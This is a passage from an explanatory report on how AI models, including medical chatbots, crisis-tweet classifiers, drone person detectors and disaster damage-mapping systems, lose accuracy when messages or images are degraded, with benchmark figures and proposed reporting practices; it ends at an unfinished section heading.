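A language model can give different advice when it receives the same message twice, so Gourabathina and colleagues measured how often this happened with the original messages and subtracted that rate. The table shows the remaining effect on advice about managing at home, in percentage points. The last column covers only messages for which a doctor's answer was available.

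| Change to the message | Advice changed | Changed to managing at home | Wrongly changed to managing at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces and line breaks | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| Dramatic language | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Average of all nine changes | 7.3 | 4.6 | 4.1 |

Typos made the advice less consistent but did not clearly push it in one direction. Lower-case text changed the advice slightly less often, but mostly towards less care. The paper's range of 7 to 9 percent covers changes of advice in either direction, and the average shift towards managing at home was 4.6 points. MIT News, in *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments*, instead described the range as an increase in suggestions to manage at home.

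The models wrongly told more patients to stay at home, but their overall accuracy on these messages did not change, presumably because they also made fewer errors in the other direction. A test that measured only accuracy would have missed the increase.

Accuracy did fall in a second test, in which the models diagnosed 1,333 cases from medical exams and dermatology. Typos lowered accuracy by about 7%, whether the models received the whole case at once or questioned a simulated patient. According to MIT News, the same kinds of changes did not affect human clinicians' accuracy in the researchers' follow-up work. If so, the altered messages still contained the information a reader needed, and the models lost accuracy because the messages did not match their training data.

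### Details that users leave out

*Beyond MedQA* (2025) points out that medical exam questions often include the patient's history and test results, which a doctor at a first appointment would have to ask for. A high exam score therefore doesn't show that a model can cope when those facts are missing.

A trial led by Andrew Bean at the University of Oxford tested whether language models help members of the public make medical decisions. Doctors wrote scenarios, such as a young man with a severe headache after a night out, and nearly 1,300 participants had to identify the likely condition and decide what to do, for example see a family doctor or go to hospital. Some used a language model, and a control group used other sources, such as an online search or their own judgement. The models had done well in standard tests without human users, but the University of Oxford's *New study warns of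 risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) reports that participants who used them made no better decisions than the control group.

Omitted details explain only part of this gap. According to the university, users often did not know what information the model needed, slight differences in wording produced very different answers, and users struggled to tell good advice from bad when a reply contained both. A more complete message would address the first problem, but not necessarily the other two. Nature Asia (2026) adds that the researchers read 30 of the conversations and found that participants often gave incomplete or incorrect information and that the models sometimes produced misleading information. Neither account includes an estimate of how much each cause contributed, so the share of the gap due to omissions is uncertain.

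*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested six newer models, including GPT-5.3 Instant, two Claude models and two Gemini models, on judging how urgently patients in 60 written cases needed care. GPT-5.3 Instant was right in 82.5% of judgements when the case included clinical data and 65.8% when it described only symptoms. For the Claude models, the figures were about 85% and 69%.

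The direction of the errors changed as well:

| Information in the case | Urgency rated too low | Urgency rated too high |
|---|---|---|
| Symptoms and clinical data | 34 judgements | 76 judgements |
| Symptoms only | 103 judgements | 94 judgements |

Without clinical data, the models underestimated urgency about three times as often. This difference is only suggestive, because the symptoms-only cases may also have been harder in other ways. The error resembles that of the river model with a failed gauge, which treated a missing reading as a normal one and underestimated the flood. Results also varied with the format of the question. On four clear emergencies, the share of answers that rated the urgency too low ranged from 17% to 50% across four formats.

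A model could avoid some of these errors by asking for the missing facts. Most of these tests cannot show whether it would, because they score a single answer and would count a question as wrong. In one of Zhu and colleagues' examples, typos led a model to answer a maths problem with 4, a number copied from the text, instead of 14. Gourabathina and colleagues' simulated conversations did include questions, but only because the researchers instructed the model to keep asking until it was confident. In the Oxford trial, many users never learned what information the models needed, which suggests that the models did not reliably ask for it.

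Users therefore have to do much of the work of deciding what to include. In *Metacognitive Demands and Strategies While Using Off-The-Shelf AI Conversational Agents* (2026), 6 of 15 people who asked chatbots about their health worried about leaving out something important. Four of the five participants over 65 used their old clinical notes to decide what to include. Someone writing from a flooded house is unlikely to have such notes.

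### Emergency messages

During a disaster, people post millions of short messages a day, and only some contain information responders can use. Imran, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Robustness of LLMs on Crisis-Related Microblogs*, tested how well language models sort such messages. They used 15,160 Twitter (now X) posts from 19 disasters between 2016 and 2019, which paid workers had labelled. The models had to assign each post to a category, such as urgent needs, damage to infrastructure, or injured and dead people.

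Three of the models came from OpenAI (GPT-4o, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5) and three were openly available (Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and Llama 2 13B), so the results show what models could do in 2024. GPT-4o did best of these, putting 80% of posts in the right category with an average F1 of 0.76. RoBERTa, an older and much smaller language model trained on labelled disaster posts, scored 0.78. Adding a few labelled examples to the instructions did not reliably improve the newer models.

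The GPT models did worst on floods, where their best F1 was 0.70, compared with 0.76 on earthquakes. The Llama models did much worse on some events, scoring as low as 0.27 on floods in Sri Lanka and 0.33 on Cyclone Idai. All six models also scored lower on disasters in countries where English is not the main language.

The most serious errors involved calls for help. GPT-4o misclassified 24% of the posts about urgent needs as posts about rescue, volunteering and donation efforts. Imran and colleagues found that it often confused appeals for volunteers or donations with reports of work already under way. This could lead staff in an emergency centre to think that somebody was already dealing with an unmet need.

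Spelling had a comparatively small effect. Each typo lowered the odds that GPT-4o would sort a post correctly by about 6%, which could be due to chance. An extra 100 characters lowered the odds by about 16%, and posts with hashtags in the middle of a sentence also had more errors. A model probably needs only a few recognisable words to sort a post into one of nine categories, so typos should affect its accuracy less on this task than on a maths problem.

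Messages that mix languages may be harder for models to handle. *SIM-UT* (2026) tested chatbots that assess patients' symptoms over WhatsApp, including one for a respiratory screening programme in India. Google's medical model MedGemma performed poorly when users switched between English and Hindi, as people in northern India commonly do in informal chats.

Even a correctly sorted message may be of little use to a rescue team if it leaves out the sender's location. Imran and colleagues' test did not measure whether models detect such gaps. Texas A&M University's *Researchers develop AI tool to improve crisis communication* (2026) describes a newer language model, CrisisSense-LLM, trained to label posts by type of event and type of humanitarian information. As of November 2026, it was still in development, and nobody had used it during an active disaster.

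## Search drones in smoke, dust and darkness

When a caller cannot describe where they are, a search team may have to look for them from the air. A drone can photograph a large area quickly, and a detection program marks possible people for an operator to check. AegisBench measures how well such programs work in disaster-like conditions, using darkened and otherwise degraded search photographs.

### How the benchmark works

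Vinaykumar and Kamasani used two collections of aerial photographs. HERIDAL shows wilderness from high altitude, and its test set has 101 images of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels with 337 people in them. SARD contains frames filmed by drones flying lower over actors playing lost or injured people. Its test set has 862 images of 640 by 640 pixels with 1,097 people in them.

The researchers trained three detectors on clear images from each collection. Faster R-CNN proposes regions that may contain a person and then classifies each one, YOLOv11 does both in a single pass, and RT-DETR is a transformer. If all three fail in the same condition, the cause is unlikely to be specific to one design.

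Next, they edited the test images to imitate nine conditions at three severities each: sun glare, muddy water and standing water for floods; smoke and firelight for wildfires; rain, motion blur and low light for storms; and dust for earthquakes. For every condition except rain, severity follows a measurable property of the image, such as contrast or brightness. Severity 3 is therefore harsher than severity 2 within a condition, but severity 3 smoke is not necessarily as difficult as severity 3 dust.

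The table gives each detector's recall on clear images and at severity 3, with its confidence threshold fixed at the value that suited clear images.

| Condition | Faster R-CNN, HERIDAL | RT-DETR, HERIDAL | YOLOv11, HERIDAL | Faster R-CNN, SARD | RT-DETR, SARD | YOLOv11, SARD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.745 | 0.792 | 0.769 | 0.879 | 0.888 | 0.891 |
| Sun glare | 0.614 | 0.682 | 0.653 | 0.629 | 0.646 | 0.666 |
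| Muddy water | 0.024 | 0.042 | 0.163 | 0.180 | 0.074 | 0.191 |
| Standing water | 0.326 | 0.472 | 0.398 | 0.489 | 0.459 | 0.495 |
| Smoke | 0.148 | 0.320 | 0.407 | 0.303 | 0.319 | 0.391 |
| Firelight | 0.401 | 0.086 | 0.145 | 0.407 | 0.118 | 0.099 |
| Dust | 0.098 | 0.071 | 0.104 | 0.160 | 0.050 | 0.058 |
| Rain | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.056 | 0.778 | 0.840 | 0.855 |
| Motion blur | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.003 | 0.398 | 0.329 | 0.478 |
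| Low light | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Rain barely affects YOLOv11 on SARD, but smoke cuts its recall by more than half, and in low light it finds nobody. An average over the nine conditions would hide these differences, which a search team needs to know.

### Smoke and dust

The benchmark simulates smoke and dust with a standard formula for haze:

brightness in the image = t × brightness of the scene + (1 − t) × brightness of the haze

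Here t is the share of light that gets through the haze. Suppose a person has a brightness of 0.8, the ground 0.4 and the haze 0.6. With t = 0.25, the person appears at 0.65 and the ground at 0.55, so the difference between them shrinks from 0.4 to 0.1.

At severity 3, smoke and dust have almost the same average t (0.25 and 0.24) and leave almost the same contrast (0.0475 and 0.0489 on a sample of HERIDAL images). Yet YOLOv11's recall on SARD was 0.391 in smoke and 0.058 in dust. Dust lowered recall more than smoke did in all 18 comparisons of detector, image set and severity. Contrast alone is therefore not enough to judge whether a detector is still usable.

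The simulated dust is brown rather than grey, patchier than the smoke, and grainy. Vinaykumar and Kamasani did not test these differences separately, but their firelight results hint at which ones matter. Simulated firelight lets through more than twice as much light as smoke, but it tints the image orange. RT-DETR and YOLOv11 did much worse in firelight than in smoke on both image sets, while Faster R-CNN did better in firelight. So the dust's colour probably causes much of its harm to RT-DETR and YOLOv11. For Faster R-CNN, the grain or patchiness seems a likelier cause.

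### Glare and rain

Glare lowered recall only moderately but produced many false alarms. On SARD at severity 3, Faster R-CNN's false detections rose from 33 to 655 and its precision fell from 0.967 to 0.513, so nearly half of the boxes an operator had to check were wrong.

Rain and motion blur were far more harmful on HERIDAL than on SARD, but much of this difference may come from how the benchmark scales them. Blur length depends on image size, so at severity 3 it is 100 pixels on HERIDAL and 16 on SARD. Most people in both sets are about 32 to 96 pixels across, which makes the blur on HERIDAL longer than most of the people. Rain streaks scale in the same way. Vinaykumar and Kamasani did not repeat the test with blur scaled to the size of the people, so the results do not show that flying higher makes rain more harmful.

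### Low light

Photographers measure exposure in stops, and each stop down halves the light. The benchmark's three low-light severity levels reduce exposure by 1.6, 2.9 and 4.5 stops. The last, the dusk exposure mentioned at the start, leaves about 1/22 of the light.

| Detector and image set | Clear | 1.6 stops | 2.9 stops | 4.5 stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, HERIDAL | 0.745 | 0.451 | 0.110 | 0.000 |
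| RT-DETR, HERIDAL | 0.792 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| YOLOv11, HERIDAL | 0.769 | 0.047 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Faster R-CNN, SARD | 0.879 | 0.419 | 0.077 | 0.000 |
| RT-DETR, SARD | 0.888 | 0.260 | 0.013 | 0.000 |
| YOLOv11, SARD | 0.891 | 0.184 | 0.007 | 0.000 |

RT-DETR was the best detector on clear HERIDAL images but the worst at the mildest loss of light. Faster R-CNN still found 45% of the people in those dimmed images, so a lack of information in the images cannot explain RT-DETR's failure.

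Vinaykumar and Kamasani checked the result at 4.5 stops in several ways. The fixed threshold could have caused the zeros, so they also calculated mAP50, which averages precision over all thresholds and counts a box as correct if it overlaps the true one well enough. It was at most 0.010 for every detector, compared with at least 0.785 on clear images. This rules out a badly placed threshold as the cause, but it does not explain why the detections are missing.

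In other conditions, the threshold seems to matter. In muddy water on HERIDAL, YOLOv11 kept about a fifth of its clear-image recall but nearly half of its mAP50. A lower threshold would therefore probably have found more people, but also produced more false alarms.

Another possibility was an unlucky training run, so the researchers trained YOLOv11 on SARD twice more with different random starting points. Over the three runs, recall ranged from 0.184 to 0.234 at 1.6 stops but was zero each time at 4.5 stops. They did not repeat the training for the other two detectors or for HERIDAL.

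As a last check, Vinaykumar and Kamasani ran the SARD-trained YOLOv11 on real photographs. They used the 300 darkest images from part of VisDrone, a collection of drone photographs, after confirming by eye that each showed dusk or night. The detector found 2 of 759 people. This makes it less likely that the collapse is only an artefact of the simulation, but it does not show that darkness was the cause. The VisDrone scenes are lit city streets, and the people in them differ in size and surroundings from the actors in SARD, so the detector might have missed many of them in daylight too. The researchers had no matching daytime images to test this.

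### Whether the people are still visible in the data

Retraining can help only if the darkened images still show the people. At 4.5 stops, the simulation multiplies brightness by 0.045 and adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.028. This shrinks a brightness difference of 0.2 between a person and the ground to 0.009, about a third of the noise in one pixel. But averaging over 100 pixels cuts the noise to 0.0028, about a third of the brightness difference, and most people in these images cover far more than 100 pixels. A person's texture is therefore probably lost, but the rough outline should often be recoverable.

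The benchmark does not separate the effect of dimness from that of noise. If dimness does most of the harm, brightening the image first might help the model detect many of the people it missed, without retraining, but if noise does, brightening would amplify the noise along with the person. Vinaykumar and Kamasani list this among their open questions.

The amount of noise also determines how soon a detector fails. In *Making the Discrete Continuous*, Pais, Faccio and colleagues (2026) darkened raw camera data to match the real sensor's noise and tested a person detector trained on raw data. Its score, on a stricter relative of mAP50, fell from 30% at 1,000 electrons per pixel to 10% or less at 10 electrons, which is more than six stops less light. It reached zero only below 3.5 electrons. This decline was much more gradual than in AegisBench, although the detector had trained on some dark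 scenes.

AegisBench's noise is not modeled on any particular camera, so another camera and detector might fail at a different light level. Simulation is still useful, because Pais and colleagues obtained similar scores on real and simulated dark images on most measures. But their real test images included fewer than 100 people at very low light, too few to reveal the collapse that appeared in the simulated images.

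### Silent failure

In most AegisBench failures, the detectors drew no box at all, rather than a misplaced one that an operator could notice. As the SARD images were darkened, YOLOv11's recall fell from 0.89 to zero, but the boxes it still drew mostly stayed on the person. Of the people it found in the clear images, it also found 202 when the images were darkened by 1.6 stops, 8 at 2.9 stops and none at 4.5 stops.

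Empty frames matter because search teams use them to decide where to look next. Suppose a planner puts the chance that a missing person is in a certain valley at 20%, and the detector gives no false alarms. If p is that chance and r is the recall, then after a flight without detections the chance becomes

p × (1 − r) ÷ (1 − p × r)

The table applies this to YOLOv11's recall on SARD, treating it as the chance of finding the person in one flight.

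| Condition | Recall | Chance that the person is in the valley after an empty result |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.891 | 2.7% |
| Smoke | 0.391 | 13% |
| Dust | 0.058 | 19% |
| 4.5 stops darker | 0 | 20% |

In darkness, the flight provides no information. A planner who relied on the clear-weather figure would still lower the estimated chance to 2.7% and probably send the ground team elsewhere.

Vinaykumar and Kamasani point out that a drone can measure the light around it, so the software could easily warn the crew when it is too dark for the detector. A similar warning for smoke and dust would be harder, because image contrast does not predict the detector's recall well.

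A separate monitoring program can look for less obvious failures. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) trained one to compare a detector's internal description of an image with that of a general image model and to reject the image if the two do not match. On ordinary photographs, the detector found 64.3% of people overall and 84.5% of those in the images the monitor accepted. The monitor does not find people itself, so somebody still has to examine the rejected images. On photographs of rain, snow and fog, the detector found 71.4% of the people in accepted images, so it still missed more than a quarter of them.

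*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) reports better results in simulated driving. In 100 difficult runs, a detector failed silently 31 times, including once when it lost a pedestrian in glare for 12 consecutive frames. A monitor caught 29 of the failures and gave no false alarms in 100 normal runs. In the two failures it missed, the detector had labelled the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, with high confidence.

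### Training on darker images

If the collapse comes partly from a mismatch between training and use, training on dark images should reduce it. Vinaykumar and Kamasani continued training the SARD detectors on a mix of clear images and copies darkened by 1.6 or 2.9 stops. They kept the images darkened by 4.5 stops for testing and reset each threshold using clear images. The last two columns of the table cover the 24 combinations of condition and severity that don't involve low light.

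| Detector | Recall at 4.5 stops, before | Recall at 4.5 stops, after | Average change in recall elsewhere | Cases more than 0.03 worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 0 | 0.121 | +0.037 | 0 of 24 |
| RT-DETR | 0 | 0.059 | −0.043 | 17 of 24 |
| YOLOv11 | 0 | 0.188 | −0.019 | 8 of 24 |

The detectors now found between 6% and 19% of the people at a severity they had never trained on, so mismatch had caused some of the original loss. But even the best detector still missed about four people in five. Faster R-CNN also improved in other conditions, although part of that gain may have come from its threshold dropping from 0.96 to 0.65. RT-DETR got worse in most other conditions, and its recall on clear images fell by 0.030.

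On the 300 real night images, the retrained YOLOv11 found 4 of the 759 people, up from 2 before retraining. Either the simulated darkness is too unlike real night photographs, or the difference between wilderness and city scenes matters more than the light.

Research on night driving suggests that real night images help train detectors more than simulated ones. *Mitigating Illumination-Induced Domain Shift in Night-Time Pedestrian Detection for Intelligent Vehicles* (2026) used several image generators to turn daytime street scenes into night scenes. Only one generator's images gave better results than training on daytime images alone. Adding real night images equal to 5% of the number of generated ones reduced a YOLO detector's miss rate at night to 17.0%, compared with 16.0% when training on the full set of real night images. A search team may therefore need only a modest number of labelled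 night photographs, provided that they match its terrain and type of camera.

### Thermal cameras

A thermal camera records heat instead of visible light, so it works in the dark. The Norwegian Red Cross uses infrared cameras to look for missing people and took part in nearly 1,500 drone searches in 2025 (Trong-Johansen and Huse, 2026, *Disse bruker drone til å finne deg*).

Automatic detection of people in thermal images is still unreliable. Büttner, Führer and colleagues (2026), in *High-resolution thermal infrared dataset for airborne person detection in SAR missions*, tested detectors on 1,988 thermal images from real operations and joint exercises with rescue organisations. Many of the people were only about ten pixels tall. The best detector trained on existing collections had an mAP50 of 0.31, and training on the researchers' own mountain images raised the best score to 0.55. All ten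 volunteers, five of whom had no experience with such images, did better than the best detector, but they had up to ten seconds per image, while the detector took about three milliseconds.

Heat can also make people hard to find in thermal images. On a hot summer day, rocks may be as warm as a human body, and a wildfire is much hotter. For *WIT-UAS*, Jong, Yu and colleagues (2023) flew drones over controlled burns in Pennsylvania. Smoke obscured most of their colour images, but the thermal camera worked through it. Detectors trained on thermal images of cities mistook the fire for people. One detector had a mean average precision of 0.444 on city images and 0.054 on the fire images. Training it on fire images as well raised that 0.054 to 0.317. A thermal camera therefore solves the problem of smoke, but the detector needs training images that include fire.

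### Searches in clear conditions

Recall on clear test images can overstate how well a detector will work in a real search. In *Open Problems in Computer Vision for Wilderness SAR*, Manzini and Murphy (2023) trained a detector that found 84.0% of the people in HERIDAL's test images. They then used it in the search for Patricia Wu-Murad, a hiker who had disappeared in Japan. In 18,759 images, it regularly missed members of the search team and labelled bushes, rocks and branches as people. Manzini and Murphy note that people in the standard image sets often wear bright, clean clothes and stand in the open, while missing people are often muddy and have taken shelter.

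Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*, found a similar problem in their own drone videos. They counted how often a person was among a detector's 16 strongest candidates. When the person kept still in earth-coloured clothes and was filmed from 60 metres or higher, even the best version of a small YOLO detector managed this in at most 7.5% of samples. With a bright vest, the rate reached 95% at 60 metres and 100% at 90 metres. The videos show only one site, and pose, height and cover changed together, so the effect of clothing alone is unclear. The camera was working normally, so this is not a data-quality shift, but it means that a team in a real search would probably achieve lower recall than AegisBench reports for clear weather, even without smoke or darkness.

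A fixed threshold may not work as expected at a new location either. Venkat and Anjali set theirs to allow 0.5 false alarms per image at one HERIDAL location, but the YOLO detector produced 0.87 per image at other locations. They also had the drone send small crops of its 16 strongest candidates to a larger model on the ground. This raised recall from 44.9% to 53.7%, but they could not establish that it reduced false alarms. The drone would have to send about 154 kilobytes per image, which could be difficult over a poor radio link.

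### Reporting results by condition

AegisBench applies one condition at a time, while a flood at night may combine darkness, rain and muddy water. Its severity levels do not correspond to measurements from real disasters, so YOLOv11's recall of 0.391 in smoke does not predict its recall in any particular wildfire. The benchmark is better suited to finding conditions in which a detector may fail, which a team can then test with its own camera.

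Vinaykumar and Kamasani propose that anyone who publishes or sells such a detector should report:

- recall in each named condition, such as night, smoke or dust, at the threshold the detector will use in flight
- a measure that does not depend on the threshold
- for blur and rain, the size of the images and of the people in them
- precision in each condition, since glare can produce false alarms without hiding many people
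- the effect of any attempted fix on all the other conditions and on real images

They also advise against using a detector as the main search method in any condition where its recall is close to zero. They do not oppose using one in daylight, when large areas would often go unsearched without it.

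## Damage maps after hurricanes and earthquakes

Emergency managers also use aerial images to find out which buildings are still standing and which roads trucks can get through. A damage map rates each building and stretch of road. People can assign these ratings by eye, but drone teams at recent disasters delivered 47 to 369 gigabytes of images a day, according to *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response* (Manzini, Perali and Murphy, 2025). That is more than the experts on site could examine.

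### How a model rates damage

Mapping software first stitches overlapping drone photographs into a single map in which every pixel has a latitude and longitude. The system then adds building outlines, which Microsoft extracted from older satellite images, and road lines from OpenStreetMap, a free public map. The model gives every pixel a score for each damage class, and the software adds up the scores inside each outline to choose one rating for the building. For a road, it adds up the scores in a strip along the line. The outline or line therefore determines which pixels count as part of the building or road.

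Satellite systems usually compare images from before and after a disaster. This helps to tell new destruction from buildings that were already in ruins, as Goudemant and Francesconi (2026) explain in *Optimizing Latent Representations for Robust Building Damage Assessment Onboard Earth Observation Satellites*.

### The system used after Debby and Helene

The drone system that Manzini and his colleagues developed, later named CLARKE, is the first they know of to assist a real disaster response. For its data, 130 annotators rated 21,716 buildings in drone images taken during the responses to ten US disasters. The researchers trained the building model on 17,624 of these buildings, from six of the disasters, and tested it on the remaining 4,092, from the other four.

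The best of eight models achieved a macro F1 of 0.511, compared with 0.175 for random guessing. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each of the five classes, so rare classes count as much as common ones.

*A Benchmark Dataset for Spatially Aligned Road Damage Assessment* (Manzini, Perali and colleagues, 2025) evaluates a separate model that rates road damage. The score is the length of road that both the model and the annotators gave a given label, divided by the length that either gave that label. Random guessing scores 0.135 overall.

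| Road label | Road lines corrected by hand | Road lines as supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.839 | 0.825 |
| Partly damaged or blocked | 0.002 | 0.005 |
| Totally damaged or blocked | 0.160 | 0.105 |
| Overall | 0.331 | 0.312 |

The model recognised clear roads well but almost never identified partial damage.

After Hurricanes Debby and Helene hit Florida in August and September 2024, the building model rated 415 buildings in about 18 minutes. Researchers checked all the ratings before any went to emergency managers. Manzini, Perali and colleagues (2025) stress in *Challenges and Research Directions from the Operational Use* that their report on the deployment does not study accuracy, and they had not yet measured how the maps affected the response. They could, however, compare the model's ratings of the same buildings under different conditions.

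### Images at a different resolution

The drone images from the two hurricanes ranged from 1.65 to 25.3 centimetres per pixel. The coarsest came from Dekle Beach, where the drone team had shrunk its map to 15 megabytes to send it over a weak connection. At that resolution, a house 10 metres wide is about 40 pixels across, compared with 250 at a more typical 4 centimetres per pixel.

The researchers considered the ratings from this map invalid and withheld them. When they later ran the model on the full-resolution map, 82.6% of the ratings were different. Two people choosing at random among five equally likely labels would disagree 80% of the time, so the two sets of ratings had little in common. However, the comparison apparently covers only 46 buildings, and it doesn't measure how much accuracy the model lost.

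Much of the change was probably mismatch, because other models rate damage from even coarser satellite images. But coarse images also contain less information. *Now you see it, Now you don't* (Manzini, Tripathi and colleagues, 2025) compared annotators' ratings of the same 15,814 buildings in drone and satellite images from three hurricanes. The ratings differed for 29.02% of the buildings, and the satellite ratings under-reported damage by at least 20.43% compared with the drone ratings. Neither set is necessarily right, since flood damage may not be visible from above, and official ratings by inspectors on the ground are often unavailable. Still, a model that perfectly reproduced the satellite ratings would report less damage than one that perfectly reproduced the drone ratings.

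### Outlines in the wrong place

Building outlines often do not line up with the buildings. *Non-Uniform Spatial Alignment Errors in sUAS Imagery From Wide-Area Disasters* (Manzini, Perali and colleagues, 2024) measured 21,619 outlines on drone maps from nine disasters and found an average misalignment of about 2.8 metres. The overlap between the original and corrected outlines (shared area divided by combined area) averaged 0.65. At that overlap, about 21% of an outline falls outside its building.

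If the outline of an intact house is shifted towards a neighbouring pile of debris, it leaves out part of the roof and covers part of the pile. The software then counts "destroyed" pixels as part of the house, even if the model has rated every pixel correctly. Roads are narrower than most houses, so a shifted line can miss the road altogether. About 9% of the road lines in the training and test data, or 59 kilometres, were off the road, where the software would rate a verge or a field instead.

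The errors come from satellite positioning, the drawing of the outlines, the drone's GPS and the stitching of the photographs. They vary in size and direction within a single map, so moving all the outlines by the same distance cannot correct them. When the researchers corrected the outlines by hand at Dekle Beach, 39.1% of the model's ratings changed.

This figure is another disagreement rate, although the paper on the building model describes it as lost performance. On the test set, where the annotators' answers were available, using uncorrected outlines lowered macro F1 only from 0.511 to 0.492. Disagreement can be much larger than the loss of accuracy, because a rating can change from one wrong class to another, and some changes are improvements. An average can also understate a serious loss in one class. With uncorrected lines, the road model's overall score fell by only 6%, but its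 score for totally damaged or blocked roads fell by a third.

In a larger trial in May 2026, drone teams in Florida and Missouri practised for a catastrophe. *Key Findings for Small UAS for Post-Disaster Damage Assessment* (Manzini, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reports that the road model labelled 35.3% of the road length as damaged, when only about 5% was. Misaligned lines seemed to be the main cause, followed by shadows, dark tar surfaces and overhanging trees. The researchers concluded that the road model was not ready for use. Some of its errors may instead come from the training data, which included no map of a completely undamaged area.

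The building model, by then a newer design, got a micro F1 of 0.834 in the same exercise, and the researchers call the model mature. When every building gets exactly one label, micro F1 is the same as accuracy. Only 31 of the 320 buildings had any damage, so rating every building as undamaged would have scored about 0.90. The score is therefore weak evidence of how well the model finds damage, and the researchers themselves say exercises do not test this well.

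### Slow connections

Slow connections caused the longest delays in 2024. Images typically became available to the model about a day after the researchers heard that crews had collected them, and someone had to deliver one map by hand. In the 2026 exercise, the two models took a combined 3.5 minutes on average, but uploading a map took about an hour, even though the networks were intact.

Running the model next to the drone team would avoid having to upload and shrink the images. Manzini and Gottron report in *AI Decision Support for Rapid Post-Disaster Damage Assessment* that CLARKE can now run offline on an ordinary laptop. But someone with machine-learning skills still has to check its output for misalignment and other faults, and that person may not be in the field.

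Goudemant and Francesconi propose a similar solution for satellites. Computers on the ground condense the image from before the disaster and send it to the satellite, which compares it with a new image and sends back only the ratings. The smallest condensed version is 0.025 megabytes, compared with about 3 for the original image.

### Cloud, smoke and oblique views

Thick cloud hides buildings, so retraining cannot recover them. *HASTE* (2026) reports that after earthquakes struck the Venezuelan coast in June 2026, researchers mapped about 72,000 buildings from satellite images and marked the 3,000 under cloud as unknown. They flagged 12% of the visible buildings as damaged. If the hidden buildings were damaged at the same rate, a map that showed them as intact would have missed about 365 damaged buildings.

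A model that does not screen out cloud can make more errors without reporting more uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Aware Wildfire Smoke Density Classification from Satellite Imagery* (2026) describes a model that rates the thickness of smoke. Cloud cut its accuracy to about 44%, yet the uncertainty it reported fell from 0.074 to 0.043 in strong cloud and 0.032 in mild cloud. The model classified cloud as heavy smoke because the two look almost identical in the colours it used. Smoke can also hide buildings, but this test did not measure the effect on damage ratings.

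Satellites often photograph an area at a slant, which creates another alignment problem. Seen from 30 degrees off vertical, a roof 5 metres above the ground appears shifted by 5 × tan 30°, or 2.9 metres, about the same as the average error in the drone maps. At 54 degrees, the largest angle in *SpaceNet MVOI* (2019), the shift is 6.9 metres, and tall buildings hide others behind them. *Improving Building Segmentation for Off-Nadir Satellite Imagery* (2021) reports that images from steeper angles are noisier and blurrier, and that a model becomes less certain about building edges. Both papers are about outlining buildings, so they do not show how much accuracy damage ratings lose.

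### Disasters absent from the training data

A model can also lose accuracy on images as sharp as those it trained on, because the buildings, terrain and damage in a new disaster differ from those in its training images. Better cameras would not fix this loss, since poor data quality doesn't cause it.

*Advancing All-Weather Building Damage Mapping to the Instance Level* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect in a public competition. Teams had to outline buildings and rate their damage using a photograph taken before each disaster and a radar image taken after it, since radar works at night and through cloud. Entries were scored by mean average precision over three damage classes. The first-round test images came from the same disasters as the training images, while the final-round images came from two new ones, a wildfire in California and a hurricane in Jamaica.

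The first-round winner's score fell from 0.513 to 0.069, and the other leading teams' scores fell by at least 70%. A different team had the best score on the new disasters, 0.182. Both rounds combined photographs with radar, so the use of radar cannot explain the drop. However, the pixel values of the new images also differed from those in training, so imaging conditions may have contributed.

A few labelled examples from a new disaster can improve a model's accuracy there. *BRIGHT* (2025), which introduced the data behind the competition, tested a model called ChangeMamba on disasters it had not trained on. Its score, which measures the overlap between predicted and true areas of damage, rose from 39.38% to 43.23% after it was given a few local examples. ChangeMamba was the best model on new disasters in that study. In *The Potential of Copernicus Satellites for Disaster Response* (2025),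 which used another dataset, it was the best model on familiar disasters but generalised poorly to new ones. The best model on one set of disasters may therefore not be the best on another.

CLARKE's score of 0.511 already reflects this difficulty, because it was tested on disasters that were not in its training data. It still did poorly on aircraft images of flooding in Pennsylvania after Debby, probably because its training data included no mountainous terrain.

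### Overconfident satellite models

Errors do less harm if a model's confidence falls as errors become more likely. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested this on 16 image models, half of them pretrained on satellite or aerial images. They left each model unchanged, trained a simple classifier on its output to recognise types of scene, and then corrupted the test images. Average accuracy on clean images was 0.84.

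| Corruption | Accuracy, severity 3 | Accuracy, severity 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud and shadow | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| Sensor noise | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Motion blur | 0.66 | 0.47 |

Calibration error averaged about 0.04 on clean images but ranged from 0.32 to 0.82 under the heaviest cloud, and nearly all the models became overconfident. At that severity, cloud covers the whole image, so some loss of accuracy is unavoidable, but a model could avoid overconfidence by lowering its confidence when the image is white. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, by contrast, calibration error on ordinary photographs fell as corruption got worse.

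Models pretrained on satellite images were no more accurate than the others under corruption, and at cloud severity 3 their calibration error averaged 0.400, compared with 0.241 for models pretrained on ordinary photographs. Their internal representations changed less when an image was degraded, which may have kept their confidence high. One model, Panopticon, does not fit this explanation, because its representations were also stable but it was the least overconfident.

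Lehmann and colleagues tried several remedies:

- Rescaling the confidence scores, using clean images, left the satellite models' calibration error at 0.403.
- Averaging five classifiers helped somewhat at cloud severity 3, but made one model worse at severity 5.
- A classifier designed to estimate its own uncertainty roughly halved the error under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images.
- Discarding the least confident 10% of answers raised accuracy on clean images, but the benefit disappeared as corruption got worse.

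The last result is a warning for any agency that plans to have people review only the low-confidence ratings. But the corruptions were synthetic, the task was to classify scenes rather than damage, and the researchers did not retrain the image models themselves, so the figures do not predict how a model built to assess damage would perform under cloud cover.

### Damage reports prompted by a place name

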